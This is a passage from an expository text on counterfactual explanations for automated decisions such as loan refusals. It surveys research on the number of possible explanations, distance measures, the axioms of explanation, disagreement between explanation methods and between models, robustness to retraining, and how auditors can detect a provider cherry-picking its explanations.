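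No other rule with the same number of yes/no features can produce more. A set of changes is minimal if it flips the decision and no smaller selection from it does. One minimal set cannot lie inside another, since the larger one would then contain changes it didn't need. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that a collection of sets drawn from d items has at most C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) members if none of the sets lies inside another. C(d, k) = d! / (k!(d − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k items from d, and ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down.

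A short proof uses the d! possible orders of the features. A set of k features fills the first k places in k!(d − k)! of these orders. Two minimal sets can't both come at the front of the same order, because one would then contain the other. Each set therefore takes up a separate share of the orders, equal to 1/C(d, k), which is smallest when k is about half of d. With five features there are 120 orders. A set of three features takes up 3! × 2! = 12 of them, so at most ten such sets fit. A set of one feature takes up 24, so at most five fit.

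Trained models can have far fewer minimal sets than this limit allows. A decision tree puts a case through a series of yes/no tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. To reach a particular leaf with the other decision, the case only has to change its results on the tests along that path that it now fails. Each such leaf therefore gives at most one minimal set, and a tree that applied the ten-out-of-twenty rule would need at least 184,756 approving leaves. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, proved that a computer can efficiently list all the minimal sets for a tree, and then counted them. Their trees for COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, used about 46 yes/no tests, for which Sperner's limit is more than eight trillion, but the median case had 13 minimal sets and the maximum was 33. For Adult, a set of census records,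 the median was 201 and the maximum 470. Many of these tests compare a number with a threshold, so some sets may differ only in which threshold they use for the same feature.

Thirteen explanations are still too many for a letter, and asking for the fewest changed features doesn't reliably narrow them to one. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) counted how many changes tie for the fewest features in models that add up the scores of many small decision trees. They tried 3,755 decisions across 21 datasets. In the 3,327 cases where the count finished within five minutes, the median was 19 tied changes, the mean about 118 and the maximum 17,697.

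These figures overstate the variety a person would notice. The models' thresholds cut each numerical feature into intervals, and the count treats each interval as a separate answer, so "an income of €35,000 to €36,000" and "an income of €36,000 to €37,000" would count as two. Preferring the smaller amount would settle the choice between those two, but choosing between more income and more years requires a common scale for comparing them.

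### Why "the smallest change" can mean several things

Providers usually take that scale from their data, which is why the two banks in the earlier example gave the same applicant different advice although they used the same formula. Agreeing on a scale would still leave the question of how to combine changes in several features. As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) explains, most work uses one of a family of distances, which may add up the changes, measure in a straight line, take only the largest change or count the features changed. The bank's own example shows how they come apart. Keep the median absolute deviation (MAD) of income at €10,000, but suppose that the MAD for years in the job is four instead of two. The applicant's three options then compare as follows:

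| Change | Sum of changes | Straight line | Largest change | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Two more years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| €2,500 and one year | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2 |

The sum is the same for all three options and for any other mix along the line. The mixed option is the closest by straight-line distance and by largest single change, but the furthest by number of features changed. All four are standard measures of closeness.

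*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the provider's distance measure may not reflect which cases the model treats as similar. Any distance measure may also be unsound when what people want from an explanation conflicts with the mathematical properties of distance, such as symmetry. The distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A, but running up a debt of €5,000 is much easier than paying one off.

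### Five changes to one loan application

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) work through a loan refusal in which the choice of distance measure has more serious consequences. The applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, and five changed versions of her application would be approved. To measure distance, they rescale income and age so that the lowest value among the six cases is 0 and the highest is 1, and they count a change of gender or employment type as 1. The last column is the sum of the rescaled changes and is not in their paper.

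| Case | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Straight line | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €25,000 | F | Temporary | 30 | – | – | – |
| 1 | €28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 | 1.3 |
| 2 | €30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 | 2.5 |
| 3 | €26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 | 1.3 |
| 4 | €35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 | 2.4 |
| 5 | €30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 | 3.5 |

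Case 1 changes the fewest features, while case 3 is nearest by straight-line distance. If the provider adds up the changes instead, the two tie. Case 1 includes a change of gender and case 3 does not, so whether she hears about gender depends on the measure. A provider that would rather not mention gender could choose straight-line distance for that reason.

Cases 2, 4 and 5 would hardly ever be nearest by any reasonable measure. Case 3 requires a lower income and a lower age than case 2, and is otherwise the same. Case 1 differs from case 4 in the same way. Case 5 changes everything that case 1 does, by at least as much, and two more features. Yet these three cases affect which case is nearest, because they set the scale. Without them, the incomes run only from €25,000 to €28,000 and the ages only from 30 to 31. The distances become 1.41 for case 1 and 1.45 for case 3, so case 1 is nearest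 by both measures. A provider can avoid this by taking its scale from the training data, but then the answer depends on who its other customers are, as it did for the two banks.

### What the axioms settle

Some of these measures may violate a principle that every counterfactual explanation should respect. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) study such principles in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. They treat an explanation method as a function that takes a model and a case and returns a set of explanations, which may be empty. They state nine properties, or axioms, that one might want a method to have, and prove which combinations are possible.

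Their example is a program that decides where to take a friend. It picks the beach whenever the weather is hot. It picks the mountains if the weather is mild and she likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. A counterfactual explanation of its choice can either remove something ("if it had not been hot") or put something in its place ("if it had been mild"). Amgoud and Cooper call the first form a necessary reason and the second a sufficient reason, and their axioms distinguish five types:

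| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Every case with this decision has these values | The program picks the beach only in hot weather |
| Sceptical necessary | Replacing these values in this case, with anything, changes the decision | For a climber on a mild day: the mild weather, or the climbing |
| Global sufficient | No case with these values gets this decision | Hot weather always rules out the cinema |
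| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values this case lacks | For a reader on a freezing day: hot weather |
| Credulous sufficient | Putting these new values into this case changes its decision | For a reader on a freezing day: a taste for skiing |

Skiing is only a credulous reason, because the program still sends a skier to the cinema on a mild day. "Another €5,000" is also credulous, because someone who had just started a job would not get a loan with an income of €35,000. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods return explanations of this type.

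They also find seven combinations of axioms that no method can satisfy. All seven include Success, which requires at least one explanation for every case. Several also include Non-Triviality, which rules out an empty explanation. Two of the conflicts follow almost directly from the definitions. Feasibility allows an explanation to use only values the case has, so it conflicts with Novelty, which allows only values the case lacks. Feasibility also conflicts with Weak Validity, which requires the explanation to change the decision, because putting values the case already has back into it changes nothing.

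Two other conflicts arise because a model may not provide the guarantee that an axiom requires. Success and Feasibility clash with Sceptical Validity, which says that any replacement for the named values must change the decision. No such explanation exists for the reader on a freezing day. The program still picks the cinema if the weather changes to mild, if her hobby changes to climbing, or if both change and she becomes a skier on a mild day. Success and Novelty clash with Strong Validity, which requires new values that change the decision in every case that has them. For example, a lender might approve only people with exactly one of two credit cards. An applicant with neither would be approved if she had one, but having that card doesn't guarantee approval, because the lender refuses people who have both.

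The remaining three combinations require something common to everyone who gets the same decision. Coreness requires an explanation to use only values that all of them share, and there may be none. Equivalence requires the same explanation for all of them, which may be impossible whether the explanation has to come from values they all have or from values they all lack.

Necessary reasons would reduce the number of explanations, because "if it had not been hot" covers every other temperature. Amgoud and Cooper think people would prefer them for this reason, where they exist. The bank's applicant has no necessary reason, because an income other than €30,000 might have been lower, and the bank would still have refused her.

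Credulous reasons, on the other hand, always exist. Amgoud and Cooper prove that any method for finding them that always gives an answer, uses only new values and changes the decision is equivalent to ranking all possible answers and returning the top one. Any ranking will do, as long as it puts changes that flip the decision above those that don't. Counting features meets this condition, and so does every distance in the tables above, so a reason to prefer one of them has to come from the purpose of the explanation.

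### Whether many candidates make the choice arbitrary

The choice need not be arbitrary even when there are many candidates. For the lender that asks for ten conditions out of twenty, 184,756 answers are equally sparse. Suppose the applicant wants the least effort, can rank the conditions by how hard they are for her, and can add up the effort each one takes. The single best answer is then the ten easiest conditions. If only the tenth and eleventh are equally hard for her, two answers tie for best. All 184,756 tie only if she finds all twenty conditions equally hard, and then she loses nothing by hearing about one set instead of another.

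The bank's applicant needs even less information to choose. If waiting a year is easier for her than finding another €2,500 of income, she should wait two years, and if it is harder, she should seek the raise. If the two are equally hard, every mixture of waiting and extra income is equally good.

A provider seldom knows how hard each change would be for a particular person, and the usual measures are a poor guide. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 online workers 20 invented loan refusals, each with two possible remedies. They chose pairs in which the remedy with the smaller plain distance was not the one they had scored as easier. Participants preferred the nearer remedy about 64% of the time and the one with fewer changes about 69% of the time. The researchers' own difficulty scores matched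 participants' preferences only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Participants also disagreed about which changes were hard. When they ranked five features by how willing they were to change them, one put credit score second and another put it last.

Choudhury and colleagues then ran a two-day study with 41 people and used each person's choices to estimate that person's own costs. In the pilot, some participants had picked a remedy only because they thought the alternative required a change that was out of reach, so the new model also included limits on what each person would accept. It predicted their preferences with 84% accuracy. The loans were imaginary, and participants did not have to carry out the changes they chose, such as a year of extra work. The result still suggests that a provider could act on the purpose "lowest cost to this person" if it is willing to ask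 people about their preferences.

A provider that doesn't ask can at least discard the candidates that are worse in every respect. de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P²CE*, do this with three costs: the average change, the largest change and the number of features changed. They keep every plausible candidate that no other beats on all three, on the ground that no single measure suits everyone. This removes cases 2, 4 and 5 from the loan table but can't choose between 1 and 3. When many candidates remain, Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, suggests that the provider imagine an ideal explanation with the best available score on every criterion and report the real one closest to it. But measuring closeness again requires a scale, this time for how much extra distance is worth one fewer changed feature, and the two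 banks could disagree about that as well.

Recourse and contestation also call for different answers here, as they did for the third law student. Of the two cases left in the loan table, case 3 suits a woman who plans to apply again, and case 1 suits one who wants to challenge the refusal. Knowing the applicant's purpose is therefore enough to choose between them, but it helps less when she suspects a mistake in her file and doesn't know where it is. She then needs to see every entry whose correction would have changed the result, and ranking the changes by effort won't identify which entry is wrong.

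Some ties will remain whatever the purpose. Hinns and colleagues break them with a fixed rule, such as taking the candidate that the search found first. They accept that any such rule is arbitrary, and say that a tie is no sign of manipulation, though frequent ties suggest that the ranking is too weak to rely on. Ignatiev and colleagues instead describe an explanation that keeps all the closest changes and joins them with "or". This follows the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account of conditionals, in which a claim about what would have happened must hold in all the closest possible situations. For the lender with five conditions, the whole list fits into "any three of these five". Most models don't allow such a short summary, and the list can grow exponentially with the number of features, or be infinite if the features are continuous.

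## How much the explanation changes with the method and the model

The number of possible changes would matter little if most methods produced the same one. Several different explanations of one decision can all be true, which researchers call the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. In *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023) measured how much ten counterfactual methods differ across 40 datasets and two kinds of model, a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). For comparison, they added SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and Anchors, which finds if-then rules under which the decision stays the same. Each of the twelve methods explained 200 cases per dataset and model, for a total of 192,000 explanations. Each method explained each case only once, so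 the study does not measure how much a method's answers vary with its random seed.

### Ten methods on one prediction

One of their cases comes from the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicted that a 26-year-old Native American widow, who worked 40 hours a week in local government, did not. One method found no explanation. The other nine changed between one and ten of her 14 features:

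| Method | Main changes | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| NICE (two versions) | Capital gain of $8,614 | 1 |
| DiCE | Capital gain of $28,533, aged 50 | 2 |
| GeCo | Married, black, aged 17, born in Hong Kong | 5 |
| SEDC | Male, never married, listed as a wife, aged 39, master's degree | 6 |
| NICE (two other versions) | Black, aged 43, born in Hong Kong, capital gain of $8,614 | 6 |
| WIT | Never married, black, aged 29, born in Ecuador | 7 |
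| CFproto | Male, self-employed, aged 44, doctorate, 51 hours a week | 10 |

A provider that wanted to keep race and sex out of the explanation could use DiCE, and one that wanted to draw attention to working hours could use CFproto. Neither provider would have to restrict the search or say anything false.

Brughmans and colleagues measure this freedom in two ways. Relative feature exclusion is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out, and relative feature span is the share that at least one explanation includes. A provider with only DiCE and GeCo could leave out any of the 14 features except age, which is in both explanations, so exclusion would be 93%. The provider could include any of six features, so span would be 43%. With all the methods, exclusion is 100% and span is 93%, since capital loss is the only feature that never appears.

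Across the 40 datasets, average exclusion among the counterfactual methods was 99.6% for both models. Average span was 62.1% for the random forest and 63.3% for the neural network. Adding SHAP and Anchors raised span to about 73%, though this figure depends partly on counting SHAP's seven largest weights as its explanation.

### What near-total exclusion means

The 99.6% is less alarming than it sounds, because a single explanation already leaves out most features. An explanation that changes one of Adult's 14 features leaves out 93% of them, and if a second explanation changes a different feature, every feature is left out of at least one of the two. The sparsest of the ten methods changed about 16% of the features on average with the random forest and 14% with the neural network, so it left out about 85% by itself. Choosing among all ten methods only raises that to 99.6%.

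A provider can omit a feature that affected the decision from an explanation only if changes to other features could reverse the decision. The formula described earlier took 0.1 off the score of everyone in a certain ethnic group. Extra income could make up for the deduction, so a valid explanation need not mention ethnicity. If the model instead refused everyone in the group, whatever their income, every valid explanation would have to include a change of ethnicity, whichever method the provider used.

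Features that every method changed were rare, at 0.4% on average. The rate was highest for monk3, an artificial dataset with six features, at about one feature for every four or five cases. Features that must change to flip a prediction can be no more common than this, except in cases where some method found no counterfactual.

The average span plus the average exclusion, minus 100%, gives the share of features that a provider could include or leave out as it liked. This share is about 62% for the random forest and 63% for the neural network. In Adult it is about eight features out of 14. It describes the provider's discretion better than the exclusion figure because it does not count features that no explanation would have mentioned.

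Some of this discretion comes from explanations that include unnecessary changes. Two of the NICE versions in the table changed the widow's race, age and country of birth along with her capital gain, although the other two show that changing the capital gain was enough. A rule that every change in an explanation must be necessary, like the one Martens and Provost used for documents, would remove the other three changes. Four of the ten methods (DiCE, SEDC and two versions of NICE) aim only for small or sparse changes, and among these the discretionary share falls to about a third.

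Even these four often give explanations with different features. With the random forest, on average 67% of the features in an explanation from one NICE version were missing from SEDC's explanation of the same case, and 54% were missing from DiCE's. 62% is a better measure of the disagreement than 99.6%.

Disagreement varied between datasets, with spans from about 20% to 100%. The type of feature seems to matter, since span was above 90% in nine of the ten datasets that contain only numbers but never above 65% in the 14 that contain only categories. Methods that look for plausible cases also gave a wider span than methods that look only for close ones, mostly because they change more features.

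The kind of model made almost no difference to how much the methods disagreed, and the spans for the random forest and the neural network had a correlation above 99%. A change that works on the random forest might still not work on the neural network.

### When equally accurate models require different changes

Suppose the bank trains a second model on the same records, and it predicts repayment as accurately as the first. The new model's score is 0.02 × income (in thousands) + 0.08 × years − 0.4, and the threshold is still 0.5. Someone with €36,000 and two years in the job passes only the original model, and someone with €27,000 and five years passes only the second. Such disagreement on individual cases between models with about the same overall accuracy is called predictive multiplicity.

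Both models refuse the applicant with €30,000 and two years. What she should do about it depends on which one the bank uses:

| Change | Distance | Original model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 more | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Two more years | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| €7,000 more | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The extra €5,000 is the nearest change under the original model, but it isn't enough under the second. The nearest change that works under both is an extra €7,000. If the bank switches models after she has found the €5,000, she needs another €2,000.

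Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, call this additional burden the cost of negative surprise. They measure it by dividing the average cost of satisfying the first model by the average cost of satisfying both, so a ratio of 1 means no surprise. For this applicant alone, the ratio would be 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. They also derive an upper limit on the cost of satisfying both models, which depends on the models' errors among the people they refuse and on how differently they score those people, but not directly on their overall error rates. Two models can therefore have similar error rates across a bank's whole customer base even when refused applicants would have to make very different changes to satisfy each one.

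They compared two kinds of advice. Sparse advice, as they use the term, is the smallest change that flips the decision. Data-supported advice must also end at a case that could plausibly occur in the data. For any one model, data-supported advice can't require a smaller change than sparse advice, because it is chosen from a smaller set of changes. They prove that it requires a change at most twice as large under an idealised search with a perfect model of the data, but they expect the difference to be larger in practice.

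They tested both kinds on two credit datasets, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit, using alternative models whose error rates were within five percentage points of the original's. Data-supported advice worked on the alternative models more often in nearly every comparison, but it required larger changes. It was still not always dependable. On HELOC, no more than about 15% of the advice computed for a linear model also worked on random forests, whichever method produced it.

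Late payments in the Give Me Some Credit data suggest why data-supported advice does better. The people whom the model rightly approved mostly paid on time. Data-supported advice was to do the same, whereas sparse advice often left late payments alone and changed something easier to change. An applicant who follows the sparse advice can get approved by one model while still looking unlike anyone who repays, so another model may refuse her. This is only a tendency, since the same paper gives a condition under which sparse advice would hold up better.

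### What happens when the bank retrains

A bank's advice can go wrong when the bank retrains its model. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested eight methods on small neural networks. For each of four datasets, they trained five networks and made 200 altered versions of each, keeping the advice fixed. Some versions had new training data or a few wrong labels, some had a different structure, and others had only small random adjustments to the weights.

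None of the eight kinds of alteration changed more than 5% of a network's predictions on average, but between 32% and 48% of the valid changes found by Wachter and colleagues' 2017 search method stopped working. That method returns cases near the decision boundary, where a small shift is most likely to change the prediction.

The table compares that search with two methods designed to find changes that last. APΔS makes random adjustments to the network's weights and searches for a change that is valid for nearly all the adjusted networks. RobX checks the scores of points around a changed case and, if they are too low or uneven, moves the changed case towards a real one in a more stable region. Each cell gives the share of valid changes that survived, followed by the average distance per feature in MAD units.

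| Dataset | 2017 search | APΔS | RobX (balanced setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 67.8%, 1.16 | 58.5%, 0.69 | 99.9%, 1.92 |
| Diabetes | 58.6%, 0.45 | 83.5%, 0.28 | 100%, 1.36 |
| Wine Quality | 60.2%, 0.31 | 95.7%, 0.24 | 99.9%, 0.80 |
| HELOC | 52.1%, 0.44 | 94.7%, 0.36 | 100%, 0.96 |

RobX's changes almost always survived, but they were 1.7 to 3 times as large as those from the 2017 search. Their size alone doesn't explain why they survived. Moving to the nearest real case with the other decision required changes about as large as those from some of the robust methods, but it was 12 to 18 points less reliable on three of the datasets.

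Results also differ widely between kinds of retraining, which the averages don't show. On the Breast Cancer dataset, 94% of the changes APΔS suggested stayed valid after small adjustments to the network's weights, but only 11% did when the network was trained again from a new random start. The method's formal guarantee covers only the small adjustments, which altered fewer than 1% of predictions. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) also guarantees validity only up to a stated amount of model change, so an applicant benefits from the guarantee only if the bank's next update stays within that amount.

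### Advice that several models accept

If the bank already has several good models, it can look for advice that works with all of them, but this often fails. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (*Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, 2025) drew groups of 10, 20 or 30 neural networks from a pool of 150, found one explanation per network, and let the majority decide each case. In up to 70% of cases, none of the explanations worked for every network in the majority.

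One solution is to choose the decision and the explanation together, by pairing each model with its own explanation. Two pairs conflict, and so count against each other, if the models decide the original case differently or if one model does not accept the other's changed case. The method selects the largest group of pairs that has no internal conflict and in which, for every outside pair that counts against a member, some member counts against that outside pair. The bank can also set the method to favour certain models, such as the more accurate ones. A pair then does not count against one that the bank prefers.

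In one example, three models refuse a loan applicant and two approve. None of the refusing models' explanations works for all three. When set to prefer accurate models, the method adopts the decision of the two that approve, and the applicant gets the loan even though most of the models refused.

The main version of the method gave every case tested an explanation that worked for all the selected models. The effect on accuracy was small. On a German credit dataset, majority voting was right 69.6% to 70.9% of the time, depending on the number of models, compared with 68.2% to 68.5% for the new method. Setting the new method to favour accurate models raised its accuracy to 70.0% to 71.0%.

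A harder objection is that a loan decision should not depend on whether the models' explanations are compatible. The procedure could refuse an applicant whom most models would approve. It also provides no guarantee for the models it leaves out, so a bank that later switches to one of those could still refuse her.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, leaves the decision alone and looks for a single change that every model accepts. The applicant has a budget δ, the largest change she can manage. Among the changes within it, the method looks for the one whose worst result across the models is as good as possible:

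minimize, over x′ with cost(x, x′) ≤ δ, the largest loss(h(x′)) among the models h

The lower a model scores the changed case, the larger its loss. The method starts by giving all the models equal weight and finds the change with the lowest weighted average loss. It then multiplies each model's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Models that gave the change a poor score now count for more, and the search runs again. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and are convex (bowl-shaped), the average of the changes found over T rounds has a worst-case loss across the n models within 2√(ln n / T) of the lowest achievable, plus any error in the individual searches. With 24 models and 200 rounds, this margin is about 0.25, which is loose. However, on five of the six datasets, running 1,000 rounds instead of 200 almost never produced more successes.

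To see what multiplicity costs, Jabbari calculated how many refused applicants in the German data could succeed with a budget of 2, measured as straight-line distance in standard deviations:

| Requirement | 24 linear models | 12 decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy one model, on average | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Satisfy every model, with a separate change for each | 64.4% | 94.5% |
| Satisfy every model with the same change | 57.2% | 53.4% |

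For the linear models, most of the loss arose because some applicants could not satisfy at least one model within the budget. Requiring a single change to satisfy all the models added only another 7 points to the loss. For the trees, nearly every applicant could satisfy each model separately, but often no single change within the budget satisfied all of them. This is probably because trees approve separate blocks of cases, which may not overlap near the applicant. Raising the budget to 3 gave 90.9% of applicants a common change, and raising it to 5 gave all of them one.

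A change that works with the bank's current models may fail with the next one. In a test with 12 neural networks on the German data and a budget of 3, the method satisfied all 12 in 94% of cases, but it satisfied all of another 50 networks it had not seen in only 20%. Requiring success with all 50 is a strict standard, since an applicant faces only one new model, but the drop is still large.

Requiring one change to satisfy several models can also widen gaps between groups. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with 12 trees and a budget of 1, people under 40 were 6.7 percentage points less likely than older people to be able to satisfy a single tree, on average. The gap grew to 29.5 points when one change had to satisfy all 12 trees.

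### Whether robust advice has to ask for more

A change that works for two models also works for each one, so the smallest change that works for both cannot be smaller than the smallest that works for one, but it can be the same size. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant whom three models reject. Asking for less than £10,000 would reverse one model's decision, whereas taking more than ten years to repay would reverse all three. Each option changes one yes-or-no feature, so the more robust change is no larger when size is measured by the number of features changed. A provider choosing between equally small changes could pick the one that works for more models.

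Robust advice can involve smaller changes than the advice people get now, because ordinary searches do not always find the smallest change. On three of the four datasets in the retraining tests, APΔS's changes were both smaller and longer-lasting than those from the 2017 search. Once a method has found the smallest change for the current model, however, it can become more robust only by choosing better among equally small changes or by recommending a larger one.

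*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) controls how robust an explanation is through a single setting, the minimum average probability of approval across a group of models. The provider would normally choose this setting, but the applicant would do the extra work. In the bank example, she would have to find €7,000 instead of €5,000 to guard against a model that the bank might never use.

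The €7,000 figure would be misleading if she wanted to contest the decision. The original model refused her because she was €5,000 short, so if the bank had understated her income by €6,000, that mistake alone would have caused the refusal. Someone told only the €7,000 figure might conclude that the mistake made no difference.

Even for recourse, there are alternatives to asking for a larger change at the start. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) finds that both ordinary and robust advice lose validity when a model keeps changing, and proposes repairing the advice after each update. This keeps the advice correct, but an applicant who is halfway through following it may find that the requirements have changed. Wachter and colleagues suggested a contractual promise, which would protect her better. If the bank agreed to honour its advice for a year, she would need only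 the €5,000, and the bank would bear the risk of retraining its model.

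## Whether an outsider can tell that an explanation was selected

A bank that promises to honour its advice for a year can still choose which advice to give. This does little harm if both sides want the same thing. Engineers debugging their own company's model, for example, welcome a long list of counterfactual explanations, since each may reveal another fault. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this a cooperative context and contrast it with adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. The bank knows that the applicant may use its explanation as evidence against it, so it has a reason to prefer one that gives her nothing to contest. It may also have many to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual in the German Credit data, which describe each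 borrower by 20 features.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe what a provider could gain by choosing which explanation to give. It could hide discrimination, which researchers call fairwashing. The maker of a self-driving car could pick an explanation that blames an accident on human error rather than the car's design. A recruiter could tell a rejected candidate that knowing Python would have got her an interview, and show her an advertisement for a Python course. An employer could give easy advice to the candidates it likes and discouraging advice to older ones. The explanation is true in every case. These are scenarios, not documented incidents. Goethals et al. add that some providers might select for good reasons, such as to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, but they doubt that a company should make that decision on its own authority.

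A provider can select a misleading explanation without intending to deceive anyone. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) compare the problem to p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, sometimes without noticing that they are doing it. A team that searches thousands of counterfactual explanations for ones that suit its customers or managers is doing something similar. It could even give the applicant and the regulator explanations that contradict each other.

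### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues begin with an invented case in which Bob, who explains a lender's decisions, tells Alice that she would have got her loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. Bob had said that he preferred explanations that change as few features as possible, but he had not told her that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man and nothing else had changed.

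To define what Bob did wrong, they describe his whole procedure. He has a set F of models, a set M of explanation methods, and a utility function u that gives each explanation a score. The candidates for an applicant x are the results of applying every method to every model:

E(x) = { A(f, x) : f in F, A in M }

Many methods make random choices, which depend on a starting number called the seed. The definition treats each seed as a separate method, so every method gives exactly one answer. Bob then ranks the candidates by u, using a fixed rule to break ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if it is not ranked first, that is, if rank(e) > 1. Alice's explanation changes two features and the one about gender changes one, so Bob cherry-picked.

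The definition depends on which rule counts as Bob's. If his real rule was "never mention gender", the explanation he gave her may well have ranked first. Hinns and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the rule is sound and that Bob settled on it before he saw the results. An outsider can't observe either of these things. She sees only the rule that Bob states, and he can look through the candidates and then state a rule that ranks his favourite first. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. In the loan refusal with five candidates, he would only have to switch from counting features to measuring straight-line distance.

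### What an auditor can check

How much an auditor can find out depends on her access, which Hinns and colleagues divide into three levels. Under full procedural access, the provider states its models, methods and ranking and hands over the code and random seeds, but this covers only what the provider chooses to state. Under partial access, some of this is missing, often the seeds or the model itself. Under explanation-only access, she has only the explanations, as a group of refused applicants would if they compared their letters.

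They tested full access on the Adult census data, with a random forest and DiCE random. DiCE random replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from the training data, then tries two features, and so on, until a change flips the decision. Bob ran it with ten seeds to get ten candidate explanations per person. He secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

He first claimed to report the nearest candidate by straight-line distance. Alice, now the auditor, repeated his work for ten people and found that some of his explanations were not the nearest. He then claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes. For the same ten people, she found that each of his explanations did change as few features as any other candidate. When she checked 100 people, eight of his explanations changed more features than necessary.

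Counting features produces many ties, which let Bob choose among explanations undetected, but an audit can still catch him. If eight explanations in 100 reveal his selection, an audit of ten randomly chosen people would miss it about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰), and an audit of 36 would miss it only 5% of the time. If Bob also had to state how he breaks ties, Alice could check the tied cases too. However, she can detect selection only if he discloses all ten seeds. If he discloses only the seeds whose results he liked, she has no better explanations to compare them with.

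An auditor without the seeds can look for statistical traces instead, since a provider who discards good explanations should end up with worse ones on average. To test this, Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seed 50 times and the explanation method's seed 50 times. They did each run twice on the same 500 people, once with every feature allowed to change and once with the sensitive features fixed, for a total of 200 runs. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. This can happen because DiCE random takes the first change that works, and fixing some features can steer it away from pointless changes.

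Differences between seeds were often larger than the effect of closing the sensitive features, including for proximity and plausibility. Changing the explanation method's seed made more difference than changing the model's, and switching to another version of DiCE made an even larger difference. An auditor who saw only one run's averages could not tell whether the sensitive features had been closed.

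This rules out only one kind of test on one dataset, using an unusually erratic method. A method that always found the smallest change would not vary with the seed, and closing features could never improve its score. Average quality is also an odd measure to use for detecting missing features. Alice could instead count how often the explanations mention sex. If the software picks features at random and none of 500 explanations mentions sex, relationship or marital status, she has good reason to be suspicious.

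Bob could reply that he leaves out features that people cannot change. DiCE lets its user do this by listing the features that may appear, as Goethals and colleagues note. Such a restriction can hide discrimination, as in the earlier example of the bank that deducted points for ethnicity. But Alice's count would at least force Bob to state the restriction openly, and a regulator could then ask whether it is acceptable.

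### What the explanations show by themselves

Hinns and colleagues prove that no one can detect cherry-picking from an explanation if the models, methods and ranking are all unrestricted. For any explanation, some method applied to some model would have produced it, so the set of candidates contains every conceivable changed case. To clear Bob, Alice would have to show that none of these ranks above the one he reported. There is no general procedure for doing so, and "above" is undefined without a fixed ranking.

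The result is close to a truism, since real auditors usually know something about the model. The asymmetry behind it matters more in practice. Alice can show that Bob broke his stated procedure by finding one better candidate that it could have produced, but to show that he followed it, she may have to check every candidate. The number of candidates is normally finite because computers store numbers with limited precision, but twenty features with ten possible values each already allow 10²⁰ cases.

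An outsider who knows that a model belongs to a limited family can detect some false explanations. Hinns and colleagues measure the complexity of a family by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases, suitably chosen, that models in the family can label yes or no in every possible combination. If a set of explanations implies a pattern of labels too complex for any model in the family, at least one of the explanations is false.

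Their example is an either-or rule on income and gender. Suppose a lender approves women only if they earn more than €50,000 and men only if they earn €50,000 or less, but claims to use a linear model. It tells a refused woman earning €40,000 that she needed a higher income, and a refused man earning €60,000 that he needed a lower one. In a linear model, extra income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so the two explanations together disprove the lender's claim.

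This test catches a provider that lies about what kind of model it uses. It would not catch one that really uses a linear model and reports a true, lower-ranked explanation. An auditor also cannot count on the model's complexity being limited. Retail banks have long used linear scorecards, but mostly by custom, and neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act restricts how complex a model may be.

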